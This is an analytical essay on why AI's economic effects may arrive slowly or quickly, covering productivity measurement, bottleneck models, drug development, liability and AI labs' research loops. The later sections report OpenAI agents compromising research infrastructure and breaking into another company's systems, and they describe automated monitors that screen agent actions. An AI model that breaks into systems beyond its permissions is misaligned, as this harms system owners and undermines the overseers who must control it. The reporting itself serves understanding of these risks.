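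In an invented example for AI, each dollar of visible spending comes with three dollars of unmeasured work, so λ/z is 4. Visible spending is 1 percent of output and grows by 40 percent a year, while capital grows by 5 percent. Official productivity growth is then too low by 3 × 0.01 × 0.35, or about one percentage point. Years later, visible spending might be 4 percent of output and growing by only 2 percent a year, while capital grows by 7 percent. Official growth would then be 0.6 percentage points too high. The error disappears when investment and capital grow at the same rate, even if firms continue to redesign their procedures.

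Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden assets from share prices. When a firm's market value is much higher than its recorded assets, they attribute part of the difference to procedures, training and similar investments. After they adjust for the hidden assets associated with computer hardware and software, US productivity is 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. This implies that the official figures understated growth by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The method depends on investors valuing firms correctly. If they overvalued technology companies, some of the hidden assets do not exist.

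In 2018, the three economists also asked whether unmeasured work on AI could explain the recent slowdown in American growth. For that to be true, firms would have had to do $107 billion of such work in 2017, between 2.7 and 4.1 times their visible investment in AI. The economists thought this possible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when spending on AI was much smaller. A later version of the paper describes the effects of AI as small but growing.

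Flat productivity figures are thus weak evidence against AI, but the J-curve is not evidence in its favour, because a technology that will never be worth the effort can look the same in its early years. Even if the J-curve is right, the delay is real, since the five workers spent a year on something other than production. Finding out whether such work is worthwhile and how long it takes requires studying individual firms.

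### Evidence from inside firms

The largest set of records comes from OpenAI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied organizations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that a firm manages centrally for its staff. Three of the five authors work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors. They found that the text ChatGPT produced for these customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among firms that had already adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers.

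This looks like deepening use, whereas Bick and colleagues found that the average American user's hours with AI at work had stayed flat. Both results could be right if more people within each firm started using ChatGPT, or if the same people received longer answers. The amount of text also does not measure how far a firm has reorganized. Nearly all of it came from ordinary ChatGPT use rather than agents, and the most common uses were writing, communication and summarizing information. Early-career employees sent many more messages than senior ones. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work.

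They also compared American public companies that had bought the product with those that had not. The buyers were larger and more valuable, and spent more on research and on the general expenses that economists use as a rough measure of investment in organization. These firms may have adopted early because they had already done some of the co-invention, or simply because they had more money and more office workers.

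Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, has better evidence that earlier reorganization helps. He used job advertisements to follow firms that moved to remote work during the pandemic. Firms choose whether to allow remote work, so a simple comparison would be weak evidence of cause. Schubert therefore used differences in how much firms competed for workers with other firms that were likely to offer remote work. When this competition raised the remote share of a firm's job advertisements by 10 percentage points in 2021 and 2022, the share that mentioned generative AI in 2023 and 2024 rose by 0.4 points. Remote work had led firms to hire more people with technical and managerial skills, and firms with such people adopted AI faster.

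The data end in September 2024 and capture what firms advertised, not what their employees did. Still, the result suggests that some firms make part of the necessary organizational changes before a new technology arrives, and that firms which missed the last reorganization will be slow in this one. Changes within jobs are easier to find than changes to whole firms. Schubert cites survey work on Danish workers by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) as showing that generative AI changed the mix of tasks in the jobs it affected.

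The most detailed evidence comes from a single software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit how many people used them or how much, so neither price nor permission restricted their use.

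*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company came close to doubling its output only in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The study compared each developer's output with their own output before they used AI, and adjusted for changes over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with use and doubled after roughly nine months.

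The gains over those nine months could reflect learning or better models. Anthropic released two new versions of Claude Opus during that time, which many developers regarded as a large advance, and He and colleagues could not separate the effects of successive models. But they could control for whatever changed across the whole company in a given month, which should include most of the effect of a new release. After that adjustment, accumulated use still accounted for a rise of about 50 percent. Developers chose how much to use AI, so those who gained most may have used it most. Even so, the result fits the view that people need practice with AI.

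The company had made the number of merged pull requests a target. The developers do not seem to have met it just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the additional requests were larger than before and more of them added features or fixed bugs. Additional working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. But merged pull requests are not the same as useful software, so the increase does not establish that customers got twice as much.

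The gain was similar for junior and senior engineers, but it was largest in code repositories created since 2022 and barely present in older ones. Bresnahan and Greenstein found something close to this at mainframe sites, where the systems most deeply embedded in the organization changed last.

Code review then became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Review time limits how much a firm gains from writing code faster. If a change takes six hours to write and two to review, and AI makes the writing three times as fast, the total falls from eight hours to four. Even if AI wrote the change instantly, the two hours of review would remain, so the firm could produce at most four times as much without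 changing how it reviews.

He and colleagues consider this company close to an ideal case and its results an upper bound for other firms. Ten months is still very short compared with the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But that is how long professional programmers needed to speed up one part of their work, at a software company that had told them to do it.

### Handing the work to AI

Much of the co-invention at mainframe sites was programming. Sites had to rewrite their own programs, but few programmers knew the new systems, and small vendors could not justify writing new versions of niche products. AI that writes good code cheaply would ease all three problems.

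This kind of work can now go quickly. Jarred Sumner reports that porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, took 11 days. The port covered 535,496 lines, or nearly 49,000 a day, and work on that scale would once have been a reason to leave an old program alone.

A port is an unusually favourable task, however. It reproduces an existing program in another language or for another system, so developers can run both versions on the same input and check whether the results agree. Nobody has to decide again what the program is for. An insurer's claims system might contain a rule that pays certain customers a week late, added decades ago by a manager who has since retired. AI can reproduce the rule perfectly, but someone at the insurer has to know whether it serves a purpose. A lack of such knowledge may also explain the weak results in old repositories at He and colleagues' company, although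 other explanations are possible, such as a lack of automatic tests.

The table separates the parts of co-invention that AI can plausibly do from the decisions that come with them.

| Part of the work | What AI can do | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing old programs | Rewrite the code and compare the results | Which of the old rules to keep |
| Connecting AI to the firm's records | Write and test the connections | Which records it may read or change |
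| Checking AI's work | Review it and point out likely errors | How much to accept unchecked, and who answers for mistakes |
| Running old and new systems side by side | Look for differences continuously | When to switch the old system off |
| Changing jobs | Draft procedures and training material | Who does what, and who loses authority or a job |

The reasons people have to make these decisions have little to do with intelligence. A manager can take an AI's advice about which records the AI should see, but the firm remains responsible if the records leak. A department head may also oppose a new procedure because it would work and halve the department. Better analysis does not resolve a conflict of interest, although it may make it harder to ignore what the firm loses by delaying.

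Some decisions also have to wait for experience. Organizations that replaced a mainframe often ran the old and new systems together for many months, at considerable cost, until they trusted the new one. AI can test a new payroll system on ten years of old data in an afternoon, which should shorten the wait. But a cautious finance director may want to see the next year-end accounts before she switches off the old system, and AI cannot make those available sooner.

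These decisions can still be made quickly. The chief technology officer in He and colleagues' study announced his target in one email. Firms can also hand over decisions that people used to make, as his company did when it let automated review overtake human review. Something similar is happening in open-source software. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little or no ownership of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members.

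Friction can therefore fall because people accept less control, even if AI has not solved the problem that the control was meant to address. The software company has seen no obvious harm so far, since it did not have to undo or repair merged changes more often than before. But slower damage would not show up in those measures. Programmers learn how their colleagues' code works partly by reviewing it, and a firm might discover only during a serious failure that nobody understands the system any longer. Hospitals and banks would find it harder than the software company did to drop a human check, because the law often requires one.

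AI that does the technical part of co-invention should also make the J-curve shallower. If the firm with 100 workers needed one person for the redesign instead of five, its measured output per worker would fall by 1 percent in the first year instead of 5 percent. The redesign might also take less than a year, depending on how much of that time the five workers had spent writing procedures rather than getting colleagues to agree to them.

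### Firms with nothing to reorganize

A new firm can avoid most of this, since it has no old programs to replace and no department heads to persuade. Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and Koning, who find that startups built around AI are smaller, flatter and more engineering-intensive than comparable firms. This could be because AI lets founders do without some of the staff and layers of management that older firms need. But founders who choose to build on AI may already prefer small teams of engineers, so the comparison does not prove that AI caused the difference.

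New organizations may have been important in the move away from mainframes too. Bresnahan and Greenstein followed only sites that already had a mainframe in 1989, so they missed any that started later and went straight to client/server computing. They believed that new sites tended to choose the new systems, but they could not test this with their sample. If they were right, computing in the economy as a whole changed faster than their figures for existing sites suggest. Surveys of established firms today could understate change for the same reason.

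This route also takes time, because new firms start small. If AI-based firms had 0.1 percent of a market and tripled their share every year, which would be extraordinary growth, they would have 24 percent after five years. Older firms would still have about three quarters of the market. They might reorganize faster for fear of losing the rest, or they might buy the newcomers and then have to fit them into their existing organizations.

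New firms spread fastest where customers can change supplier easily. A startup that sells translations can win a customer in an afternoon. One that sells accounting software to a hospital still has to wait for the hospital to change its own procedures, so the co-invention falls to the buyer instead of the seller. Even with few managers, a new bank needs a licence, and a new hospital needs both a licence and a building.

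## Steps that stay slow: physical work and regulation

Thinking faster does little to speed up a new hospital's construction or licensing. Concrete needs time to set, and an inspector has to walk through the finished wards. If AI speeds up the rest of the work, steps like these take up a growing share of the total time, until they determine how long the project takes.

### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented the underlying argument in 1967, when he was considering how much faster a computer could become. If a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, then

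speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, 60 of them for desk work and 40 for trials, and AI makes the desk work 100 times as fast. The desk work then takes 0.6 weeks and the whole project takes 40.6, about two and a half times as fast as before. Making the desk work another 100 times faster would save about four days, while shortening the trials by a tenth would save four weeks.

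Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. In 1988 John Gustafson, another computer scientist, assumed instead that people with more computing power take on bigger problems. A team with almost free desk work might compare thousands of designs and test only the best one. The trials would still take 40 weeks but would be more likely to succeed. If the team found enough volunteers, it could also run ten trials at once and get ten results in the time of one, because the law limits how soon a particular result can arrive but not how many arrive each year.

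### Tasks that are poor substitutes

Economic growth depends on quantities as well as waiting times, so economists use a different formula, based on the elasticity of substitution. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When it is zero, inputs are needed in fixed proportions, as in a recipe where extra flour is useless without extra eggs. When it is above one, the economy could in principle produce output without one of the inputs.

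*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, assumes an elasticity of substitution below one and calls the result a "weak link" production function. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The paper builds on William Baumol's observation that when productivity rises quickly in a sector such as farming, its products become cheap and its share of the economy often shrinks. Sectors that improve slowly then make up more of the economy and hold back its growth.

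For two equally important tasks, done in amounts A and B, with an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is

output = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

If A and B both start at 1, output is 1. If AI raises A to 100 while B stays at 1, output rises only to 1.98. Even if A grows without limit, output only doubles.

The limit depends heavily on the elasticity, and economists use very different values. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume an elasticity of 0.3. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States. The table gives the limit in the two-task example for each value. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links will delay the largest gains from AI. In one of his illustrative calculations, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for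 a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent.

| Elasticity | Highest possible output, starting from 1 | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | Would produce Jones's 19 percent |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | Jones and Tonetti's assumption |
| 0.45 | 1.76 | Low end of the US range |
| 0.5 | 2 | The example above |
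| 0.67 | 4 | Would match the fourfold limit in Davidson's growth model |
| 0.87 | About 100 | High end of the US range |
| 1 or more | No limit | Tasks that substitute easily |

Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. They point out that estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are an upper bound on it, because firms can also respond to prices by moving a task from people to machines. They also looked at what American businesses spend on computers. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. Instead, that share fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as chips improved enormously.

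This is good evidence that the elasticity is below one, but not that it is as low as 0.3. The limit is 1.35 at an elasticity of 0.3 and about 100 at 0.87. Nobody has observed what an economy does when the price of cognitive work falls a thousandfold, so the weak-link model alone is not enough to rule out a very large gain.

The gain is more certain to be small when AI improves only a small part of the economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist. At an elasticity of 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent.

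Even a limited gain could briefly look like a takeoff if it came quickly. A 19 percent rise adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth if it takes 20 years, but about 9 points if it takes two. Conversable Economist expects changes of this size to take a few decades.

### When the slow tasks speed up too

The limit also rises if people leave the automated task and help with the slow one. In the two-task example, half the workers do each task. If everyone moves to the second task once AI does the first, B doubles and the limit rises from 2 to 4. The documentation of *GATE* warns that its assumption that workers move smoothly between tasks could make AI's economic effects arrive too fast in the model. An accountant may need years to become a nurse, and more nurses would not shorten a year-long trial.

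The limit disappears only when AI can do the slow tasks too. At an elasticity of 0.5, the highest possible output is 1 divided by the share of tasks that remain slow. It is 2 when half are slow, 10 when a tenth are, and 100 when a hundredth are. Most of the gain therefore comes when the last slow tasks are automated, which is why Jones thinks the economy must automate the vast majority of its weak links before growth speeds up much.

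Jones and Tonetti find a similar pattern in the past. They calculate that if American businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks that machines did in 1950, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines for the same tasks would have added little. The calculation depends on when each task was automated, which they estimated with ChatGPT's research tool, a measurement they call "heroic".

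They also simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. These numbers come from a preliminary draft and may change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites an earlier draft with much slower growth, in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion perhaps becomes visible some time after 2100.

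Critics can accept the model and still expect much faster growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, mainly because it expects automation to happen sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about when AI will take over the slow tasks, which the formula does not determine.

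### Testing a drug

Drug development combines desk work that AI already does with trials that it has not replaced. Rentosertib is an experimental treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports that AI identified the protein the drug acts on and designed the molecule. DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç* reports that the company tested only 78 molecules, finished early discovery in 18 months, and was ready for human trials in less than two years, compared with the usual four or five.

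The drug then entered ordinary trials. In the 71-patient Phase IIa trial, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on a placebo. A larger trial still has to confirm this. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient in Phase III had received a dose. The company plans to enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects the path from the start of Phase III to approval to take three to four years under favourable conditions.

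Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much time AI has saved. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives several months as the usual length of Phase 1 and up to two years for Phase 2. Suppose that these phases together take two years, Phase 3 and approval take three and a half, and the work before trials takes four and a half, for a total of ten years. Cutting the earlier work to two years reduces the total by a quarter, to seven and a half years, and eliminating it entirely would still leave five and a half.

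These totals exclude waits between phases, which can be long. Rentosertib's Phase IIa results appeared in a journal in June 2025, and the first Phase III patient received a dose about fifteen months later.

AI might help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. According to the tracker, which uses figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), about 70 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 percent pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent pass Phase 3. Multiplying these rates gives about six successes for every hundred drugs that enter trials. If better choices doubled the Phase 2 rate, the same number of drugs would produce twice as many successes, although no trial would finish sooner.

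It is too early to know whether AI achieves this. According to the tracker, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed by October 2026, and at least two earlier candidates had failed in trials. Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, with a decision due in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, so people dispute whether it counts as an AI drug.

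Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI will need experiments on people to extend knowledge in fields such as medicine, and that societies probably won't allow a rapid increase in such experiments. If future systems learn from much less data, as the AI Futures Project expects, they might need fewer trials to find a good drug. But a Phase III trial also has to convince people who did not design the drug, and measuring the effect of a year's treatment takes at least a year.

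A regulator could accept 12-week results instead and save 40 weeks per patient. To do so safely, it would have to know that patients who improve after 12 weeks are still better after 52, which can only be learned from longer trials. It could also accept the risk and let the company sell the drug while the longer trial continued. The wait therefore depends partly on biology and partly on how much risk the regulator will accept.

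### Robots and plants

The AI Futures Project's reservation about robots and factories is reasonable. Engineers can copy a robot's software at almost no marginal cost, but every additional robot needs motors, metal and a place on a production line.

Suppose manufacturers build 100,000 general-purpose robots in one year and double production every year after that, which would be extraordinary for a complex machine. They would need ten years to build 100 million robots, about 3 percent of the number of workers in the world. The robots might do several times as much work as the same number of people, since they could work day and night. If AI helped manufacturers double production every six months instead, they would reach 100 million in five years. Faster production growth would matter more than better robot software by then, but suppliers of motors, batteries and chips would have to grow just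 as fast.

One slow supplier could hold up all the others. In slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones gives ASML's chip-making machines as an example of a weak link. A robot maker that needs more chips may have to wait for a chip plant, which may have to wait for ASML's machines, just as AI companies wait for data centres.

Industrial robots took over welding and spray-painting in car plants, yet total factor productivity in American vehicle making rose by only 1.7 percent a year between 1987 and 2017, compared with 12.8 percent in the computer industry, according to Jones and Tonetti. Those robots repeated fixed movements, so their record is weak evidence about machines that could learn a new job from instructions. Jones and Tonetti also cite Moravec's paradox, that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines. Evolution gave people good vision and dexterity but did not prepare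 them for chess. If the paradox continues to hold, the remaining physical tasks may be among the last that AI can take over.

### Predictions about people

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence of slow adoption in high-stakes work is a list of about 50 uses of "predictive optimization", in which systems predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, and use the predictions to make decisions about them. Some estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, for example, or whether a parent will mistreat a child. Most rely on decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression on a few chosen facts. Few use more complex machine-learning methods, and none use transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots.

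They conclude that adoption in these areas lags decades behind invention, largely because of safety concerns. A complicated model is hard to test in every situation it may face, and regulators such as the FDA often enforce caution. Another possible explanation is that a simple regression predicts a person's future about as well as a complicated model, so there is little reason to switch. The list alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one kind of AI.

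Epic's sepsis tool is an awkward example for them. It missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts, which supports their claim that laboratory testing can miss serious faults. But hospitals were already using the tool when the faults came to light, so neither regulation nor caution had kept it out. The case is better evidence that such tools need slow testing under real conditions, whether or not anyone insists on it.

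### Professionals who did not wait

The AI Futures Project claims that professionals start using AI without waiting for their institutions. It cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

The Project doesn't say how many people were surveyed or what they were asked, so the figure for doctors may include very light use. The legal figure also looks suspiciously high. The fastest rise Bick and colleagues found in the share of American workers using AI for their jobs was 3.4 points in a quarter, and a rise of 60 points in a year is more than four times that pace. Lawyers may have adopted AI unusually quickly, but the two legal surveys may also have asked different questions or reached different people. The Project's own doctor finds the 76 percent plausible,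 but he works in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people probably adopt new software earlier than elsewhere.

Even with lower numbers, the reply would be right that many professionals can use AI without permission. But a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision under her own licence and is responsible for the result. The systems on Narayanan and Kapoor's list feed predictions directly into an institution's decisions. A hospital that let a chatbot discharge patients would face questions about testing and blame that the doctor's private use doesn't raise. The economic effect also differs, because a doctor who checks her treatment plans with AI may make fewer mistakes but can't see many more patients if she still has to examine each one.

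The boundary is not always clear, since a busy professional may start to approve whatever the chatbot proposes. The Project mentions lawyers who had to admit that AI had invented cases they cited. Those lawyers had effectively handed over part of their job, although they remained responsible for it.

### Who pays for mistakes

Liability can delay a product even when it is safer than a person. Suppose medical software saves 20 dollars per case but causes one serious injury in every 100,000 cases, and the seller pays 5 million dollars in damages for each injury. Expected damages are 50 dollars per case, so the seller loses money even if it keeps the entire saving. If a doctor made the same mistake twice as often, her own insurer would pay for it. The seller would have to charge more, persuade hospitals to share the risk, or wait for lawmakers or courts to change who pays. Cheaper copies of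 the software would not help, because the damages rise with every case.

Liability can also speed up adoption. If courts treated failing to consult AI as negligence, hospitals would have a strong reason to buy it. In either case, the timing depends on courts, insurers and lawmakers as well as the software.

### Rules that move in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor cited the European Union's AI Act, which puts strict requirements on high-risk uses of AI, as one of the legal limits on how fast AI can spread. In July 2026 an amending law postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

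The postponement gives companies more time before the high-risk duties apply, but it does not settle who pays when software injures a patient. Some buyers may also wait to see the final requirements. A forecast that treats regulation as a fixed delay can therefore overestimate or underestimate how long adoption takes.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to help cut red tape and suggests that AI's influence over regulation could become a feedback loop. It cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. However, officials who use AI often do not necessarily let it decide what the law should be, and a persuasive system could also be used to argue for stricter rules.

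Accidents can also lead to tighter rules. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. The crash led to new curbs, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Trading programs could still act in a fraction of a second, but they could not trade during a halt.

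## Whether takeoff depends on adoption across the economy

Slow adoption of AI by hospitals, factories and courts can delay an AI takeoff only if the takeoff depends on their using AI. The AI Futures Project thinks it does not, because AI laboratories can use their own models to build better ones, which then do more of the work of building the next. If so, slow adoption elsewhere would delay economic growth but not new capabilities.

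Laboratories are well placed to adopt AI early. According to the AI Futures Project, they are not heavily regulated, their staff are extremely skilled at using AI, and "no particular obstacle" keeps them from using the latest models quickly. The Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, also depends on the government and the military adopting AI. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, which *AI 2027* had not forecast until late 2026. These contracts don't guarantee that the military uses the products much.

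AI researchers also expect a long delay between AI being able to do work and employers using it for that work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of a question can shift such forecasts by 10 to 15 years, which is too little to explain the 69-year gap.

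### One turn of the loop

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six kinds of work: deciding what to study, designing the study, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Researchers use successful ideas to train the next model, which they then use in the next round of research. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which measured themselves and have a commercial interest in the results.

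The clearest change is in programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company was merging in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude as without any AI, but Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it has found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

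Code has to run on chips, so compute is the first source of friction. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company's compute had also grown a lot, so agents can't explain all of the increase. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. Agents now use the same pool of compute. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day at customers' prices, and earlier in the year the share of research compute that went to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

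A shortage of compute can also reduce the value of a good idea, since some improvements work only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until the laboratory gets more compute. Laboratories may have favoured algorithmic ideas that need more compute because their compute was growing. If so, AI researchers with a fixed supply of compute could look for different ideas.

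People still make most of the important choices. OpenAI's agents devote very little of their output to high-level planning. More than half of the tasks they completed that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model in April 2026 proposed a better next step 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for its best model the previous November. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

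In September Anthropic published an index that rates how much of its AI research Claude does, on a scale from 0 to 5. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26 percent of the work had reached level 4 by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work had reached level 5, where AI needs no person. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages.

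These shares describe who does the work but don't measure how fast research advances. OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI doubts that the overall pace of research will keep up with such figures, because the hardest tasks to automate take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

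Somebody also has to check the results. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Claude now reviews every proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic calculates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

Security checks cause much less delay, because AI does nearly all of them. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time. An automated monitor checked each action before the agent could take it, usually within seconds, and blocked one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw only about 50 of them. If a person had to spend ten minutes on each of the 100,000, Anthropic would need more than 400 full-time reviewers. Requiring this human review would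 slow the loop far more than the current monitors do.

### How strong the loop has to be

Even a working loop can lose speed. If each generation of AI helps research by less than the next generation requires, progress slows down unless the laboratory keeps adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it keeps speeding up while those inputs stay constant. In their model, this happens when

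r × e × c > 1

Here, 1 percent more research effort eventually improves algorithms by r percent. One more point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities raises research effort by a proportion e, and a 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds c/100 of a point to the index.

Algorithms have improved roughly threefold a year, and research effort has grown at about the same rate, so r is about 1. Based on Epoch AI's data, c is about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if e is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

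Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive in that time, as its staff estimated, each point raised their productivity by about 9 percent (1.09^16 ≈ 4). They would have had to become more than nine times as productive for each point to add 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

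That conclusion depends heavily on r. In one estimate on their list, algorithms improve tenfold a year. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold a year since laboratories began to run so many agents, which would raise the threshold. The staff's fourfold estimate is also probably too high. The data are too poor to show whether the laboratories' gain exceeds the threshold.

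An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Once AI has reduced that process's compute to zero, the laboratory needs half as much compute as before, and it can save no more until AI can improve the other process.

Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration is more likely to begin with narrow skills, such as optimizing code, where a computer can check the answer quickly. An Anthropic experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one illustrates what this might look like. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of a performance gap in a week. AI agents closed 97 percent of it with 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly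 to full-sized models. If laboratory progress were mostly of this kind, AI could improve very fast on benchmarks and still be unable to do most jobs. The economy would then change slowly even if employers were eager to use AI.

### The pauses of 2026

The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that no particular obstacle kept laboratories from using their latest models. In July 2026 OpenAI found that some of its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. They had also broken into another company's systems, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

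On 7 August, preliminary tests suggested that Astra, an OpenAI model not yet released, might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's safety rules. From then on, researchers could run it only in more secure environments. According to Tech Brew, OpenAI said it was slowing development overall, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum."

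OpenAI reported that in the week after the August restrictions, the compute allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59.2 percent. Compute for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the other models had been using about three times as much compute as the Astra class, and that total compute fell by only about 2 percent. The restrictions therefore delayed work on the frontier model much more than they reduced research as a whole, because researchers shifted most of the compute to less advanced models.

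This was friction in the strict sense, since the technology worked and OpenAI limited its use anyway. The company was also highly skilled with AI and was not waiting for a regulator's approval. The delays lasted weeks, compared with years for a new drug, so by themselves they would hardly change a forecast of takeoff. They would matter more if they recurred with every model while research got faster. If a new model takes 40 weeks of research and 4 weeks of security work, security takes up 9 percent of the total time, but that share rises to a third if AI cuts the research to 8 weeks.

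The effect of a restriction also depends on whom it covers. If a company withholds a model from customers but lets its own researchers use it, the company gives up revenue but the loop continues. A restriction on internal use slows the loop directly.

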